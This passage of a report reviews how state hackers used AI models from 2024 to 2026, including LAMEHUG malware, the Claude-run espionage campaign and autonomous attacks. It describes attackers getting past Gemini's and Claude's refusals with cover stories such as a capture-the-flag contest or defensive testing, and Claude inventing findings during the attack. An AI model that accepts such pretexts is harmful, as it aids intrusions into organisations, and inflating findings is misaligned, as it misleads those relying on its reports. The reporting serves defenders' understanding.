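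Nobody assigned MFA at random, so organisations that used it may also have been more careful in other ways. A second part of the study partly addresses this objection by looking at 7,861 accounts with MFA where attackers had the correct password and tried to use it. MFA still stopped 98.6% of the attacks. Codes sent by text message failed in 1.66% of cases, compared with just under 1% for Microsoft's authenticator app.

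These are averages, and crude attacks dominate them. According to Help Net Security's *What Microsoft’s 2025 report reveals about the new rules of engagement*, password guessing accounts for more than 97% of attacks on identities. A skilled attacker who has chosen a particular victim is harder to stop. Meyer and colleagues cite a 2019 Google study of consumer accounts in which extra login checks stopped every automated attack and 96% of bulk phishing, but only 76% of targeted attacks. For a scholar whom a state group has singled out, 76% is probably a better guide than 99%. MFA doesn't help against Emerald Sleet's method of emailing experts to ask for their views.

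Microsoft acknowledged part of the problem in the brief, saying that attackers were turning to social engineering to reach its employees because they all used MFA or signed in without passwords. Criminals also sell services that bypass the ordinary kinds of MFA. Microsoft helped disrupt one of these, Tycoon2FA, in March 2026, and phishing linked to it then fell by 92%, according to Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026).

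Microsoft's advice has changed accordingly. *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025) repeated the 99% figure but specifically recommended "phishing-resistant" MFA, which includes passkeys. Passkeys work only on the genuine website, so a fake login page cannot capture and reuse them.

### Was Microsoft selling the cure for its own problem?

Gary McGraw objected that Microsoft should be securing its models instead of selling defences. He meant "black-box" models, which customers can use but not inspect. Bajak, who reported the criticism, printed no reply from Microsoft.

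The brief partly supports this complaint. Microsoft told its customers to guard against prompt injection by checking and filtering what users type, keeping logs, and regularly updating and fine-tuning their models. This leaves customers to make up for a flaw in a product they did not design. By March 2026, Microsoft was also recommending Prompt Shields, its own service for detecting such attacks.

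In Microsoft's defence, it did not only sell tools but also said in the brief that it had taken measures to "shape the guardrails and safety mechanisms around our models", although it gave no details. More secure language models would have done little about several of the dangers in the brief. Criminals can guess passwords without AI, clone voices with another company's software, and ask a model for a phishing email that looks like ordinary business correspondence.

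McGraw's suspicion of the commercial motive is harder to dismiss, because the only experiment Microsoft described in the brief tested a product it put on sale less than seven weeks later. Microsoft also presented the results as applying to analysts at every level, though it had reported only on novices.

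## How serious did the companies judge the threat to be, and has that judgement held?

In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI described state groups' use of AI as real but minor. Microsoft had a reason to exaggerate the threat from hackers, because it sells security tools, and a reason to play it down, because it profits from language models. The description was about right at the time. By late 2026 it was badly out of date, because state hackers and criminals had begun to use AI agents (models that plan, use tools and act over many steps with little human prompting) in real attacks.

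### Three separate judgements

In its post, Microsoft wrote that its research with OpenAI had not identified "significant attacks employing the LLMs we monitor closely". It did not define "significant", though drafting phishing emails evidently did not count. The words "we monitor closely" limit the claim much more, because they restrict it to models whose use the two companies could watch, mainly OpenAI's own. Neither company would have seen a hacker use a rival company's model, or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Even on OpenAI's service, Microsoft's method of detection could have missed unknown groups and careful known ones.

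Second, neither company had yet seen hackers' use of AI produce "particularly novel or unique" attack techniques. Microsoft thought the groups were using AI as another productivity tool. This judgement is about methods rather than harm, since a group that goes from sending ten phishing emails a day to a thousand becomes more dangerous without inventing a new technique.

The third judgement came from OpenAI, which wrote that GPT-4 offers "only limited, incremental capabilities" for malicious tasks beyond what people can already do with public tools that don't use AI. OpenAI based this judgement of what GPT-4 could do on earlier "red team" tests, in which it worked with outside security experts to assess how useful the model would be to an attacker. It added that the five groups' activities were consistent with the results. The tests are better evidence than those activities, because the hackers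 were only starting to explore the model and had probably not found everything it could do.

OpenAI stretched this claim in the line under its headline by applying the limit to "our models" in general. The comparison with existing tools also leaves out time and skill. A beginner may need a model's help with a task that an expert could always do.

### What outsiders expected

Two of the people Bajak quoted that day commented on the threat itself. Amit Yoran, chief executive of the security company Tenable, said that of course hackers were using the models, since "that decision was made when Pandora's Box was opened". Edward Amoroso, a New York University professor and former chief security officer of AT&T, accepted that the threat might not be immediately obvious, but predicted that language models would "eventually become one of the most powerful weapons" in every state's military offence.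 He gave no date, so his forecast is hard to prove wrong.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had published a more testable forecast, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, three weeks earlier, on January 24, 2024. The NCSC draws on classified intelligence as well as public sources, and it had no stake in OpenAI. It judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of attacks over the next two years. It expected the threat up to 2025 to come from improvements to existing methods, and thought more advanced uses unlikely before then. It also estimated how much AI would help different attackers with different tasks, on a scale that rises from "minimal uplift" to "moderate uplift", "uplift" and "significant uplift".

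| Task | Highly capable states | Other capable states, firms that sell to states, organised criminals | Less-skilled hackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researching targets | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift | Uplift |
| Deception, phishing and passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant uplift, from a low base |
| Malware and other attack tools | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Moderate uplift, from a low base |
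| Moving through a network after breaking in | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | No uplift |
| Extracting data | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

This fits what Microsoft and OpenAI reported, since the five groups had used the models mostly for research, scripts and messages. But the NCSC was less reassuring about the consequences, because it expected better versions of ordinary attacks to do more damage even without new techniques. Its forecast also assumed no major breakthrough in AI during the two years.

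### Forest Blizzard's malware and the open model

Forest Blizzard, the Russian military intelligence group, was the first of the five to expose the weakness in the companies' phrase "monitor closely". On July 10, 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, received reports of emails that impersonated ministry officials. The emails were sent from compromised accounts to executive government authorities, according to The Hacker News (2025). They carried malware, which CERT-UA named LAMEHUG, that collected information about the victim's computer, searched the user's folders for documents and sent what it found to the attackers.

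Malware has done this for decades, but it normally contains the commands it needs. LAMEHUG instead contained plain-English requests, which it sent to a language model, and it ran whatever commands came back. To the user, it appeared to be an image generator. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) calls the malware PROMPTSTEAL and describes it as the first that Google had observed querying an LLM in live operations. The model was a version of Qwen, an openly available family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The malware reached it through Hugging Face, a platform that hosts such models, probably using stolen access tokens.

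OpenAI had closed Forest Blizzard's accounts in 2024, but it had no control over Qwen. Hugging Face could cancel a stolen token once it knew of the theft, but if the group ran its own copy of Qwen, no provider could block its access.

The attribution of the LAMEHUG malware to APT28 is good but not certain. CERT-UA made the link with moderate confidence, according to *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software*, a notice from Ukraine's state communications security service, SSSCIP. Google named the group without that qualification, as did MITRE's *LAMEHUG* (2026).

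The group probably gained little from the new technique, because any competent programmer could have written the necessary commands in advance. Leaving them out may make the malware harder for security software to recognise, but the malware then fails if it cannot reach the model or if the model returns a faulty command. Google called such malware "nascent". It listed five malware families with AI features, of which it had seen three in real operations and considered the other two experimental.

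Google also found that hackers could get help from its own model, Gemini, after it had refused. A hacker with links to China asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a compromised system, and Gemini declined on safety grounds. The hacker then claimed to be taking part in a "capture the flag" contest, where security enthusiasts practise breaking into systems, and received useful information. An Iranian group pretended to be a student with a university project. These cases make the one refusal that Microsoft reported in 2024 less reassuring, because a determined user could have tried again with a better cover story.

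But using a chatbot can also expose hackers. The Iranian group asked for help with a script that contained the address of its control server and an encryption key. Google used this information to disrupt the group's wider campaign.

### The espionage campaign that Claude largely ran

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a much more ambitious use of AI. Its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation against about 30 organisations, including major technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers broke into a handful of them. Anthropic judged with high confidence that the attackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002.

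The attackers chose the targets themselves, then built a system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The system split each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own and gave them to several copies of Claude. The attackers claimed that they worked for real security firms and that Claude was helping with defensive tests. Claude mapped the targets' networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value.

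People approved the most important steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to attack and deciding which data to take. In one example from the report, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work and that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each campaign.

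Claude overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting login details that did not work or presenting public information as a secret discovery. The attackers had to check its results, which Anthropic regarded as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The attackers' other tools were mostly standard open-source security programs.

Several security specialists doubted the account. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes the researcher Daniel Card, who called it "a marketing stunt", and reports Kevin Beaumont's complaint that Anthropic had published no "indicators of compromise". These are technical traces, such as internet addresses, that let defenders check whether the same attackers have been in their own systems. A consultant quoted by The Stack made the same complaint. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator who had expressed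 alarm that people who wanted "regulatory capture" were manipulating him. He meant rules that would favour companies such as Anthropic over their competitors.

Beaumont's point is the strongest because, without those traces, outsiders could not confirm who the attackers were or what they had done. Microsoft's and OpenAI's 2024 posts had the same weakness, but Anthropic made a much bigger claim.

TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* repeats a different objection from Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group. He refused to believe that attackers could get models to do things "that nobody else can", and asked why the models gave them what they wanted 90% of the time. He seems to have misread the figure, which was Anthropic's estimate of Claude's share of the work, not of how often it complied with requests. Anthropic also explained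 how the attackers got round Claude's safeguards, and their methods resemble the false stories that Google had seen.

The 80–90% figure remains uncertain. Anthropic based it on the speed, number and pattern of requests, which peaked at several per second. (It first published "thousands of requests per second" and corrected this the next day.) That speed is good evidence that nobody was typing each request. It is weaker evidence of how much of the skill came from Claude and how much from the people who had designed the system around it. Microsoft later described the same case more modestly, as one in which AI "assists in orchestrating a campaign".

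Even on that reading, the attack was serious. A state group had used a leading commercial model to break into major companies and government agencies, and had used it for far more than answering questions.

### Microsoft's assessment in March 2026

Four months later, Microsoft reported that hackers had built AI into their routine work, using it to write phishing messages, translate, summarise stolen data, fix malware and set up servers. People still chose the targets and decided when to attack. Microsoft had seen early experiments with AI agents but no large-scale use, and it attributed the lack of large-scale use mainly to problems with reliability and operational risk. It described malware that calls an AI model at runtime as "experimental and uneven".

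Google had reached a similar view the month before. Its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes productivity gains in reconnaissance, social engineering and malware development during the last quarter of 2025.

Microsoft's most striking example was Coral Sleet, a North Korean group that was not among the original five. It had used agents to create fake company websites, set up remote infrastructure, and test and deploy malicious code. It had also got around a model's safeguards to produce new malicious code. Microsoft had forecast this use in February 2024, when it listed "LLM-optimized payload crafting" as a technique without linking it to any group.

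The same article mentions Emerald Sleet, but it only repeats the 2024 announcement's account of the group's research into the Follina flaw. It is not evidence that the group had since done anything new with AI.

### Autonomous attacks later in 2026

Microsoft published its annual Digital Defense Report on October 1, 2026. In *The CISO Cheat Sheet to Microsoft Digital Defense Report 2026*, a summary for heads of corporate security dated November 3, Microsoft (2026) described rapid progress since Anthropic's case. It reported that models carried out complete attacks in laboratories without human help between April and June, and that autonomous attacks began to appear in the real world in July.

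In the laboratory test, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each completed a 32-step attack on an imitation company network. The network had no defenders to notice the intruder and shut it out, so the test shows that the models could link many steps together, but not that they could do so against a defended network. The UK AI Security Institute's own tests gave a similar result. GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a corporate network, which the institute estimated would take a person about 20 hours.

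Microsoft also wrote that open-weight models were only about seven months behind closed ones at orchestrating attacks. A hacker banned from a company's best model may therefore have to wait less than a year to get similar help from an open-weight model, which nobody can switch off.

In early July, the security company Sysdig documented the real-world case, which it named JADEPUFFER and Microsoft called the first automated ransomware extortion attack. Microsoft had seen other AI-run intrusions with some of the same features. In all of them, the attackers got in through internet-facing systems with known software flaws that the owners could in principle have fixed. *Storm-3168* (Weizman and Mudi, 2026) described related attacks on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, in which the attackers misused the identities that programs use to log in, explored the victims' systems and deleted some of their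 resources.

Microsoft wrote that the volume of AI-run attacks remained low and that people still played a meaningful part in directing most complex intrusions.

This caution may have become outdated quickly. The report generally covers the period up to June 2026, and newer cases appeared within weeks. On October 21, Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) described how a state group, Storm-0940, had used an agentic tool called ARTEX in an attack involving ConnectWise, whose software IT firms use to manage their customers' computers. The attack let the group misuse application logins across many organisations' Microsoft 365 systems. The title calls the campaign "AI-driven", but the summary says only that ARTEX helped to "accelerate" it, so it is unclear how much AI contributed. Still, the title also calls the campaign "large-scale",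 whereas in March Microsoft had not seen hackers use agents on a large scale.

Two weeks after that, Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) reported that hackers had used ARTEX to search GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for login secrets that people had left there. Agents then used these secrets to act inside the affected organisations. These few reports suggest that hackers' use of agents had moved beyond isolated experiments, but they do not measure the total volume of attacks, which may still be low.

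### Which of the 2024 judgements were right?

The statement about novel techniques was probably right when Microsoft made it. Google, a competitor with its own models and investigators, described hackers' typical use of AI in 2024 as technical support. But this was the first of the three judgements to become outdated, when LAMEHUG appeared in mid-2025. Part of the idea behind it still holds, since Microsoft's own team of test attackers says that AI does not create a new class of attack but greatly reduces the effort of finding and using existing ways in. That is less reassuring than it sounded in 2024, because by 2026 the median time between the discovery of a software flaw and the creation of a working attack was under 24 hours.

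The claim that there had been no significant attacks is harder to check, because only Microsoft and OpenAI had the data. It was probably true of the models they were watching, and the later accounts don't contradict it. But it no longer held for the wider threat by September 2025, when GTG-1002 used Claude in a campaign. Microsoft and OpenAI could not have seen that campaign by watching OpenAI's service, so their narrow wording was honest, but it made the claim less useful for judging the overall danger.

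OpenAI's judgement of GPT-4 has the best support, since it rested on tests and not only on what investigators found. Anthropic's account of the 2025 campaign also supports it. That campaign depended on models that could follow complex instructions, act in long loops and operate other software, and Anthropic wrote that these abilities had been absent or much less developed a year earlier. The judgement may well still be true of GPT-4, but it is no longer true of OpenAI's models in general, because one of the two models that completed the 32-step attack was OpenAI's.

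The NCSC forecast the timing well. It considered advanced uses unlikely before 2025, and both LAMEHUG and the Claude campaign came during that year. Its clearest mistake was probably estimating that AI would give even highly capable states only "minimal uplift" in moving through a network after breaking in. According to Anthropic, Claude did much of that work four months before the forecast period ended.
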